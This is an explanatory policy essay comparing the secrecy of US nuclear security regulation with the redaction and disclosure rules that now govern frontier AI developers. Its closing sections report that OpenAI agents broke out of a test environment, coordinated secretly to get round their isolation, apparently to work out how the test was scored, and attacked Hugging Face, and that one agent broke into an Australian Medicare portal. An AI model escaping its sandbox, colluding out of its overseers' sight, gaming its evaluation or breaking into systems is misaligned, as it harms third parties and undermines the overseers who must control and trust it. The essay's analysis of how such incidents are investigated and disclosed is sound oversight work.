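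The NRC gave its public reasons in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Drawing on 25 years of experience, it said inspectors should judge a plant's overall security instead of working through a list of separate requirements. It also cited the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up nuclear development, and President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency.

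The industry had asked for more. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute recommended that the NRC stop leading the exercises at operating plants, and it repeated the request in September. Its representatives argued that oversight works better when it focuses on improving a plant's defences than when it produces a pass or a fail. The argument has some merit, because managers may spend their effort disputing the scenario if a defeat counts against their plant, and the staff complained of this.

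Lyman called the new arrangement "akin to a professional wrestling match" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He mainly objects that a company should not set its own test, and the NRC's papers support him more than its press material does. In a background note to the commissioners, the NRC staff listed three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment that the NRC supplies, and scenarios that the NRC writes. The staff noted that none of these applies when the agency observes a plant's own exercise, and that mock attacks still revealed weaknesses that inspectors could not easily see in a plant's security plans.

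Lyman also thinks the change is legally doubtful. The 2005 law tells the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and to reduce conflicts of interest as it judges "necessary and appropriate". The NRC could argue that watching an exercise counts as evaluating it. If it dropped all three protections, it would have more trouble explaining how it had reduced conflicts of interest. The commissioners did not settle the legal question, but told the staff to write a transition plan by June 2028.

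According to Lyman, the proposed security rule of June 2026 would go further by redefining sabotage in terms of the radiation dose the public would receive. If attackers caused a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC would not count it as radiological sabotage, because the expected doses would be within its limits. A dose standard has some logic, since the NRC's job is to protect people from radiation, but guards who let attackers melt a reactor core have failed badly even if the containment building holds, and relying on the containment during an attack would be risky.

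### Did secrecy make this easier?

Secrecy about individual plants probably helped the NRC a little. In 1998 the dissenters could point to failures at 27 plants, while in 2026 opponents had only national totals, which gave people living near a particular plant and their representatives in Congress no specific cause for alarm. Residents near a plant that had failed twice would have had a strong reason to object, but they could not have known about the failures.

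The decision itself was fairly open. The NRC staff's paper, *SECY-26-0015* (2026), appeared in the agency's public library on February 18, about six weeks before the vote, according to its catalogue entry. The staff also held public meetings in August 2025 and January 2026, although their paper refers to some discussions as "closed public meetings". The paper reports the industry's views at length and names no public-interest group.

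Politics probably mattered more. The president had ordered the NRC to reduce burdens on the industry, and almost 25 years had passed since September 11. According to Lyman, the industry had also nearly won the same change before the attacks, when most security results were public. If he is right, openness alone would not have saved the tests then either.

The 2026 changes also make the remaining public information less useful. The NRC is dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and a defeat will no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff told the commissioners that the yearly report to Congress would need a new format because inspectors would no longer formally decide who had won. New inspection procedures, including the one for mock attacks, took effect on July 1, according to an NRC meeting notice. The 2025 count of two defeats may therefore be the last full-year count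 the public gets.

This is a bad time to stop recording results. The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but without recorded results it is harder to tell whether guards are losing the exercises more often. Companies will also design the exercises, so an easy scenario could hide a decline even from the NRC.

The agency's new openness about its methods is also hard to reconcile with its secrecy about results. In their public paper, NRC staff explain that the agency will stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow "unattended openings" in a plant's security boundary. Inspectors will look for such weaknesses in other ways, so disclosing this may not matter much. But an attacker would surely find it more useful than knowing which plant's guards lost an exercise in 2019 and have since corrected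 the problem.

Nobody outside the NRC can say whether the same few plants keep losing security exercises, how quickly they recover, or whether the guards at any of them got worse after 2004. The NRC could answer part of this with little risk by releasing each plant's results from the first rounds of exercises after 2004, with the tactics blacked out. Plants have changed their defences many times since then, and the NRC could leave out any weakness that might still exist elsewhere.

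## Could cleared outsiders check what the public could not see?

The NRC keeps security information from the public, but some people who don't answer to its managers can see it or ask to. They include scientists with security clearances, groups that challenge a licence in a hearing, members of Congress, state officials, and the agency's own Inspector General. If these people can find the NRC's mistakes and get them corrected, the public loses less from secrecy. A committee of the National Academies probably came closest to doing this, though it needed nine months to get its conclusions published.

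### The National Academies and the fuel pools

Used reactor fuel, called spent fuel, stays hot and highly radioactive for years. Plants first keep it in deep pools of water and can later move it to dry casks, which are heavy sealed containers cooled by air. After September 11, the media carried conflicting claims about whether terrorists could attack this storage or steal fuel for a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material. Those claims led Congress to ask the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, for an independent study, according to ScienceBlog's *spent nuclear fuel storage poses terrorist threat*, a copy of the Academies' press release.

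The NRC paid for the work through a grant, but the Academies chose the 15 members of the committee, led by the physicist Louis Lanzerotti. In July 2004 they sent a classified report to Congress, the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security.

The committee believed that knowledgeable terrorists might choose to attack the spent fuel pools. An advocacy group, the Nuclear Security Coalition, put this passage near the top of its extracts, *Safety & Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2005). If an attack drained a pool, the metal tubes around the fuel could in some conditions catch fire, and the fire could spread and release large amounts of radioactive material. The committee recommended spacing out the hottest fuel and adding water sprays. It was less worried about dry casks, which it thought would prevent large releases in every attack it had examined. It also thought terrorists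 were unlikely to steal enough fuel for a dirty bomb.

The National Research Council committee also criticised the secrecy. Members of the public had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shared too little, and the agency's staff had answered that the public had no "need to know". In *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the book edition of its public report, the committee fully agreed that the NRC should withhold information useful to terrorists. But it found that the restrictions also kept the NRC's analyses from plant owners and cask makers, who needed them to fix weaknesses. Outsiders without clearances could hardly have established this, because they didn't know what the companies had been refused.

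### The argument over a public version

On November 12, 2004, the Academies asked the NRC to review a proposed unclassified version, according to the title of the agency's reply, *NAS Document* (2004). The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2005-0229* (2006) lists a note that an NRC lawyer wrote on February 9, 2005, about the agency's legal authority to withhold security-related information. The agency was apparently still working out its legal grounds for withholding information almost three months after the Academies' request.

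In March the NRC published comments criticising the committee's report, about three weeks before the public could read it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the study's director called the comments "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings. Even if the criticisms were right, readers could not yet check them against the report.

The public version came out on April 6. Lanzerotti said it contained every finding and recommendation in the classified report, with only national security and safeguards information removed. The Academies therefore seem to have kept their conclusions intact, although readers could not see all the evidence behind them. It is less clear which passages the two sides had disputed. The Commission had asked its disclosure task force to look particularly at the mosaic theory, so the dispute was probably at least partly about items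 that were harmless on their own.

### Terms for the next study

The task force concluded from the dispute that the NRC and any outside body should agree, before work starts, on who controls publication, and should put the agreement in the document that awards the money. Cyr and Reyes passed this lesson on to the commissioners in May 2005. The security clause in the Academies' grant was standard text that nobody had adapted to the study.

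This is sensible advice, since both sides would have gained from knowing the rules in advance. But several of the terms that the task force suggested would also have strengthened the NRC's position:

- the outside body would submit drafts early enough for the NRC to review them;
- the award would set out a process for deciding what to leave out of the public version;
- breaking the publication terms would count as a breach, and the NRC could withhold payment or end the agreement.

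The task force also noted that contracts gave an agency firmer control than grants, including procedures for approving work before publication. It suggested that an award could give the power of approval to the NRC, the recipient, or both jointly. It also proposed mediation, perhaps by the Department of Justice, which would have been an odd choice because it had promised in 2001 to defend agencies that withheld records.

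All five commissioners approved the recommendations in June 2005, and Merrifield asked the agency's lawyers to draft model clauses, according to the NRC's voting record. If those clauses had given the NRC the power of approval, a committee would have needed the agency's permission to publish criticism of it. A fairer version would let the agency remove only information that a named law protects, give it a deadline, and send disagreements to someone who works for neither side.

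The Academies could recommend changes but not order them. Congress later told the NRC to pay for a two-part study of the lessons from Fukushima, which also followed up the earlier recommendations, according to a post on the agency's blog, *Taking a Look at an Independent Review of Spent Fuel Pool Safety* (Burnell, 2016). The second part appeared in May 2016. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NAS Report on NRC's Deficient Spent Fuel Pool Regulation Echoes UCS Criticisms* (2016) reported that the Academies had found serious deficiencies in the NRC's work on fuel pools since 2001. The Union had been making the same criticisms for years, so it had a reason to stress the harsher findings. The Union also reported that about 75 per cent of the spent fuel at American reactors was still in pools.

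### How a party to a hearing asks for SGI

An intervenor is a person or group that joins an NRC hearing, often to oppose a licence. To join, they must show that the licence affects their interests and raise at least one acceptable "contention", a specific claim about law or fact that matters to the decision and is supported by references and expert opinion.

Access to SGI has further conditions. The information must be necessary to put forward or argue a specific contention. The person who will read it must have the knowledge, skill, training or education to use it, so a residents' group usually has to find its own engineer or security specialist. That person must also pass the same background check as others who handle SGI. The presiding officer then normally issues a protective order, and the parties argue about the documents in closed session.

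The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a group must explain why it needs a document it has not read. NRC staff often make the initial decision, even though they may be defending the licence in the same hearing. The procedure also depends on the Commission agreeing to hear the subject, and in the best-known case it refused.

### Diablo Canyon: the right to be heard

In December 2001 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company asked the NRC to license up to 140 dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked for a hearing on the environmental effects of a terrorist attack, and the Sierra Club and a resident, Peg Pinard, joined the request. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of their decisions and tell the public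 that they have done so.

The Commission refused, saying that an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, that nobody could calculate its probability, that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive information. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four arguments in an opinion by Thomas (2006).

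The judges had trouble reconciling the claim that attacks were "remote and speculative" with the agency's "top to bottom" security review, an inconsistency Congressman Markey had also raised in 2004. They noted that the NRC already studied likely weapons and weak points without putting a number on the chance of an attack. They also said the group had asked only about the range of likely effects, not the worst case.

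The judges accepted that security might change how an agency follows NEPA, but not that it could excuse the agency from following it. They said that people could still contribute information even if the public could not see the results, and that the NRC had not explained why it was unwilling to listen. The court did not order the NRC to release any document or hold a hearing.

Despite the ruling, the NRC still held, over Commissioner Jaczko's dissent, that NEPA did not require a terrorism review, and it kept to that position outside the Ninth Circuit. Another appeals court sided with the agency in a 2009 New Jersey case.

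### What the group received

The NRC's staff published a draft of a new environmental assessment in May 2007 and the final version that August. They concluded that even in the most severe plausible attack, the nearest resident would probably receive well below 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. The draft named none of the security studies behind it. The final version named eleven, and the staff added six more in November.

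The group asked for full copies under a protective order. Its lawyer and one of its experts already held security clearances. In January 2008 the Commission refused that request but told the staff to list their sources and justify each deletion under FOIA. By the end of the case, the group had received:

- the titles of all 17 security documents, and an index of the FOIA exemptions that the staff were claiming;
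- redacted copies of the documents, released on February 13, 2008. They included studies of an airliner hitting a field of casks and of a large explosion beside one, listed in the NRC's *Diablo Canyon ISFSI Environmental Assessment References (Redacted)* (2008);
- a redacted copy of one more memo, which the staff had left off the index by mistake.

The Commission did not let the group see:

- the full versions of the redacted documents;
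- the details of the attacks that the staff had judged plausible, or the amount of radioactive material they assumed each would release;
- any of this in a closed hearing, because the Commission refused to hold one.

The redacted papers were still useful. According to *Initial Brief for Petitioner*, by the group's lawyers Curran, Spielberg and Fraser (2009), one was a 2004 policy memo that let the staff ignore attacks that would not kill people soon afterwards. The staff admitted referring to the memo's criteria when they chose assumptions for the radiation estimates. The lawyers suspected that the staff had also used those criteria to leave out attacks that would mainly contaminate land. The staff replied that they had used intelligence to select credible attacks, but the group could not test that answer without seeing the list.

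The Commission agreed to consider land contamination and non-fatal illness, but it would not let the group question how the staff had chosen the attacks. The group's lawyers called what remained "an almost meaningless exercise". They were arguing their client's case, but it is hard to see how anybody could usefully dispute the effects of attacks they weren't allowed to know about. The Commission heard oral argument in July 2008 and ruled against the group in October.

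Jaczko dissented from the January decision. He called the majority's reasoning "circular" because the majority had faulted the group's arguments after denying it the information it needed to make them. He also wanted the presiding officer to decide whether to grant protected access, as the agency had done in earlier cases.

The group's own scenario was a fire inside a cask that would make about 7,500 square kilometres uninhabitable. The National Academies committee had worried about such fires in pools, but its conclusion about casks supports the NRC's position. That gives an outsider some independent reason to believe the staff's general result, but the reason comes from the Academies' cleared scientists rather than from the hearing. The committee had not studied Diablo Canyon in particular.

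### No right to a closed hearing

The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), in an opinion by the same judge, Thomas. The court ruled that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, so the Commission could decide whether to hold one.

The judges relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. Under that ruling, an agency can have a duty to consider environmental effects even when it is allowed to keep its analysis secret. The judges acknowledged that the Navy could not even confirm that it had weapons at the site, while the presence of casks at Diablo Canyon was publicly known. They still applied the principle, and saw no reason to treat parties to a hearing differently from the general public, even though the lawyer and the expert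 had clearances and the NRC might already have had procedures for closed hearings.

There are good arguments for the NRC's position. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and the Commission said that the range of conceivable attacks was "essentially limitless", so a hearing on them might never end. But the government had already cleared both people. The presiding officer could have limited the hearing to a few scenarios, and the court questioned the claim that a hearing was impracticable. The group's lawyers cited earlier rulings to support a closed hearing, including one from 1977 about Diablo Canyon itself.

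The court also assumed that the staff had withheld everything lawfully, because the group had not contested the FOIA exemptions. The agency had relied partly on Exemption 2, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Milner* three weeks after the ruling. But the exemptions for classified and legally protected information probably covered most of the deletions, so a challenge might not have gained much.

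### Secret studies behind a public rule

The other Ninth Circuit case concerned a rule for all reactors. In 2007 the NRC revised the design basis threat, its standard for plant defences, and left out attacks from the air. Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York challenged the decision, arguing among other things that the agency had improperly relied on information the public could not see.

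All three judges rejected that argument. Hall (2009), writing for the majority in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, said that Congress had specifically allowed the NRC to keep SGI from the public, and that the agency could use its own files when making rules. The challengers therefore had to argue without the NRC's detailed studies of how particular plants would withstand an airliner.

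The judges divided over whether the decision itself was reasonable. The NRC said its studies confirmed that a crash was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release enough radioactivity to harm the public. It also relied on other agencies to stop hijacked aircraft. Hall and one colleague accepted this, noting that only the government has anti-aircraft weapons.

Thomas, who had written the 2006 opinion, dissented. He wrote that the NRC's conclusion contradicted every study available in the record, including some the agency had commissioned. One study he cited, by Argonne National Laboratory, had warned that a crash might cause "serious damage if not total meltdown".

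The NRC may have been right, because newer studies of specific plants could reasonably replace older general ones. But outsiders especially needed to see the newer studies because the published evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion. The majority asked only whether the NRC's decision was reasonable, the usual standard when courts review an agency. Under that standard, judges can uphold a secret analysis that nobody outside the government has checked. In 2009 the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, although the court had not ordered it to.

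### What Congress and the states could do

Congress has more power than the other reviewers because it can change the law and because Section 147 does not let the NRC withhold SGI from congressional committees. In the Erwin case, however, Congress's right to see the secret papers was of little use until the press revealed that there was something to look for.

Even a direct instruction from Congress may not determine the outcome. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the design basis threat and to consider 12 factors, including threats from the air. The NRC considered air attacks but left them out of the design basis threat, and Hall ruled that a duty to consider a factor is not a duty to include it.

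State governments have had less success. The California Energy Commission asked how the NRC had considered sabotage when deciding where to put the Diablo Canyon casks and how to space them. The NRC replied that the details of specific security measures were SGI, which it could not release to the public. Attorneys general from seven states supported a proposal to shield reactors from aircraft with steel beams and netting, but the NRC rejected it.

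Some state officials see protected documents, as Tennessee's radiation office did after the Erwin spill. They can ask the NRC questions, but they generally can't tell the people they represent what they learned.

### The Inspector General and the gag clauses

The President appoints the NRC's Inspector General, who can demand the agency's records and interview its staff. The office examined the case of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom in detail, but it does not appear to have ruled publicly on the Oconee redactions.

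The Inspector General and Congress depend on employees who are willing to talk. In 2012 Congress required every federal non-disclosure agreement to state that it does not override an employee's right to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the NRC had not fully complied.

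Everyone with access to classified information signs a standard government agreement, which has included the required statement since July 2013. Employees who signed before then should have received a notice, and the Office of Special Counsel had advised agencies that an email was enough. The investigators found no sign that the NRC had sent one. The omission weakened employees' knowledge of their rights. It also weakened the agency's protection of secrets, because the NRC could not enforce the agreements of more than 1,800 employees.

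Three memoranda and a template that the NRC used with other agencies also lacked the statement, as did a form that the NRC was turning into a non-disclosure agreement for people with access to its computer systems. The Inspector General attributed the failures to ignorance of the law. A December 2012 memo from the agency's lawyers had summarised the new Act but had not expressly mentioned that all such agreements needed the statement.

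The report does not identify anyone who kept quiet because of a missing clause, and says only that whistleblowers may have been affected. But shortly before the Act passed, an official had ordered Lawrence Criscione, one of the Oconee engineers, to stop sending restricted papers to Congress. A notice the following year would have informed his colleagues of their rights. NRC managers generally agreed with the findings in 2024. The Inspector General had examined the question because Senator Charles Grassley asked every inspector general to do so that March, more than a decade after the NRC should have sent the notice.

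### The four kinds of review compared

The table covers the normal position for each kind of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication | Can the reviewer force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies committee | The Academies, after a request from Congress | Classified information and SGI that the NRC provides for the study | Disputed in 2004–2005; the Academies published after the NRC's review | No, it can only recommend |
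| Intervenors in a hearing | They put themselves forward, and the NRC decides whether to admit them | SGI if the NRC finds a need to know; at Diablo Canyon, only redacted copies | The NRC, through redactions and protective orders | Sometimes, through a court, which can make the NRC redo its analysis but rarely dictates the result |
| Congress and state officials | Voters, or the governments they elect | Committees can obtain SGI; state officials need a need to know | Committees have some choice; state officials may not disclose SGI | Congress can, by passing a law; states can only comment or sue |
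| Inspector General | The President, with the Senate's consent | The agency's own records and staff | The Inspector General, who leaves out protected information | No, but the NRC must report what it has done about each recommendation |

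## What may AI developers withhold on security grounds today?

Congress and the Inspector General can demand much of what the NRC keeps from the public. Few outsiders have comparable rights to information from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has passed nothing like Section 147 for AI. The main American rules are state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make large developers publish safety documents but let them decide which passages to black out on security grounds. As of December 2026, California's law is in force, New York's is about to take effect, and the main duties under Illinois's begin in 2028.

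### What a developer has reason to protect

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Some companies publish the weights of some models, but none of the laws requires it.

The security measures around the weights are a harder case, because the state laws require large developers to describe them. A thief would learn very little from a statement that few employees can access the weights, but would get a good deal of help from a plan of the network that holds them.

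Developers also learn of unrepaired flaws in their own systems or in someone else's. The case for keeping such a flaw from the public is strong, but that case usually ends once the owner has fixed the flaw. It does not justify keeping the flaw from the owner, who cannot fix it without being told.

Developers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The result of such a test may be safe to publish even when the details are not. For example, a company could report that its model exceeded a danger threshold in biology without publishing the model's answers.

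### California's rule on redactions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps with weapons, commits certain crimes without supervision or escapes control. With each new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

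A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets;
- its cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

A developer may also redact material to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it could argue that even the explanation is too sensitive to give in full. It must keep the redacted text for five years.

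SB 53 does not tell any agency to check the redactions. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for up to $1 million per violation, and could presumably argue that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply. The five-year rule would help by preserving the evidence. But the Attorney General doesn't routinely receive the full text, so somebody would first have to suspect that a particular redaction hid something it shouldn't.

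Suppose a company finds that its model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a pathogen. It could reasonably redact the name of the step, say that it had removed a biological detail for public safety, and still publish the finding that the model had crossed its danger threshold. If it also redacted the finding, readers would learn only that a biological detail had been removed.

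The company might not need to redact anything. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments, and a writer can leave a detail out of a summary without marking or justifying the omission. This seems a bigger gap than the one the redaction rule leaves. The main protection against it is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

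### Reports that only officials read

SB 53 also requires reports that the public never receives. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Both kinds of report are entirely exempt from the state's public records law, including any harmless pages. The office must also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is plausible for a report written during an emergency, but the act sets no end date for the exemption.

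Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep that report vague to avoid identifying anyone.

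California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's best model and no one was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require the company to tell California.

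Employees can also disclose information. A developer may not use a contract to stop staff whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, but not to journalists. It is limited to those staff, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees too.

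### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows redactions on the same grounds, and developers must likewise justify each one and keep the full text, according to the amended bill on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle their risks, which may lead them to redact more as well as disclose more.

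Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law day to day and can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but that lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits.

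Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may make the auditor read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied and explain any material deviations.

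The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, they still get it "with redactions". An accountant or engineer hired by the company may therefore know more about its compliance than the officials who enforce the law.

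The act exempts any unredacted report held by the state from its freedom of information law, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain a full copy sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. It would have been simpler to give officials the full report and rely on that exemption to keep it private. Still, an auditor who has read the redacted passages can object if the company uses redactions to hide a breach of its own framework, and neither California nor New York requires anyone to make that check.

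New York and California each allow for a future federal incident-reporting system that could replace their own. Under the New York act, a company that switched to the federal system would have to send the state a copy of each report when it filed the report. California can accept a federal rule under which the state receives no reports.

### Europe gives the regulator more

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to them. An American company might therefore have to withhold passages from European officials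 if the US government had classified them.

Signatories give the public much less information than they give officials. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and security matters in the files they receive.

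But the Commission does not have to accept a company's account. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code also commits signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It covers more incidents than the state laws do. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

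### A framework and an accord in Washington

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Officials wrote a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. On September 9, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release the framework and objected to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. The government may have good reasons to keep test results secret, but its reasons for keeping the rules of the review from companies and the public are less clear.

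On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company would face no penalty under it for hiding a serious finding from its auditor or the public.

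The table compares the five sets of rules, taking the European code for companies that have signed it.

| Rules | Who decides what the public sees | Who outside the company sees the full text | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nobody by right, though officials receive incident reports and risk summaries | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
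| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Nobody by right, though officials receive incident reports and risk summaries | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the new state office may add rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, under its security rules | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, within the code's limits | The AI Office, unless a national security law prevents it | The Commission can demand information for itself and impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review |
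| White House accord | The developer | Possibly its outside auditor, on terms the two agree | Nobody under the accord itself |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI admitted this publicly the same month, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

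OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. On August 26, the day OpenAI published its own report, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published theirs. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored. It could hardly have reached these findings without OpenAI's internal records.

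OpenAI published a good deal about a serious security failure within about five weeks of discovering its own role in it. But it could decide whether to let investigators in, which ones, and what to show them. SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a right to investigate an incident.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would have to count as deception of the developer. Agents secretly organising to get round their isolation comes close to that, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive it. A lawyer could still argue that the agents had merely escaped OpenAI's notice. If OpenAI did file a report, the public could not get it through a records request.

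### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched billions of its agents' earlier test and training runs for similar behaviour, and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on November 23 show who learned of it and when. The dates below, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* unless another source is named:

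- **June 19.** An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the date as June 18, probably because of the time difference.
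- **August 12.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach.
- **Early September.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention it. OpenAI later said that Altman didn't know, although others in the company did, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.
- **September 10.** At 2.42 am OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.
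- **September 11.** Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check.
- **September 15.** The agency confirmed the flaw, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
- **September 19.** The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard, as did the country's AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

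The email said that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. The data it saw included non-public statistics, but the agency rated the impact as low.

The government waited 83 days for this news, including at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. OpenAI has not said that it withheld the news for security reasons. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he apologised and conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial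 information.

Security would have been a weak justification for the delay anyway. Publishing the flaw in August would have invited other attackers to use it, but telling Services Australia privately would have let the agency close it. Each week of delay left the portal open to anyone who found the same weakness. Once its staff began testing, the agency took only two working days to confirm the problem, and that confirmation was enough for it to take the portal offline.

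The government had its own reasons to control the timing of disclosure. On September 18, after news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, a ministerial aide asked whether the company would publish this one too. Garrett McDonald, who ran the agency's cybersecurity, agreed that they should find out. He later texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". His reason does not appear in the messages. His staff were still checking their logs, which is a fair reason to wait a few days. But the portal had already been offline for three days, and the ministerial briefing noted the likely media interest.

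### A matter of discretion

Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email, the breach "might not have been discovered" by Australia. That makes the company's decision to report especially important, and at the time the decision was almost entirely its own. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that telling the authorities was at their discretion. By September 18, OpenAI had adopted its own timetable, promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed minor investigation.

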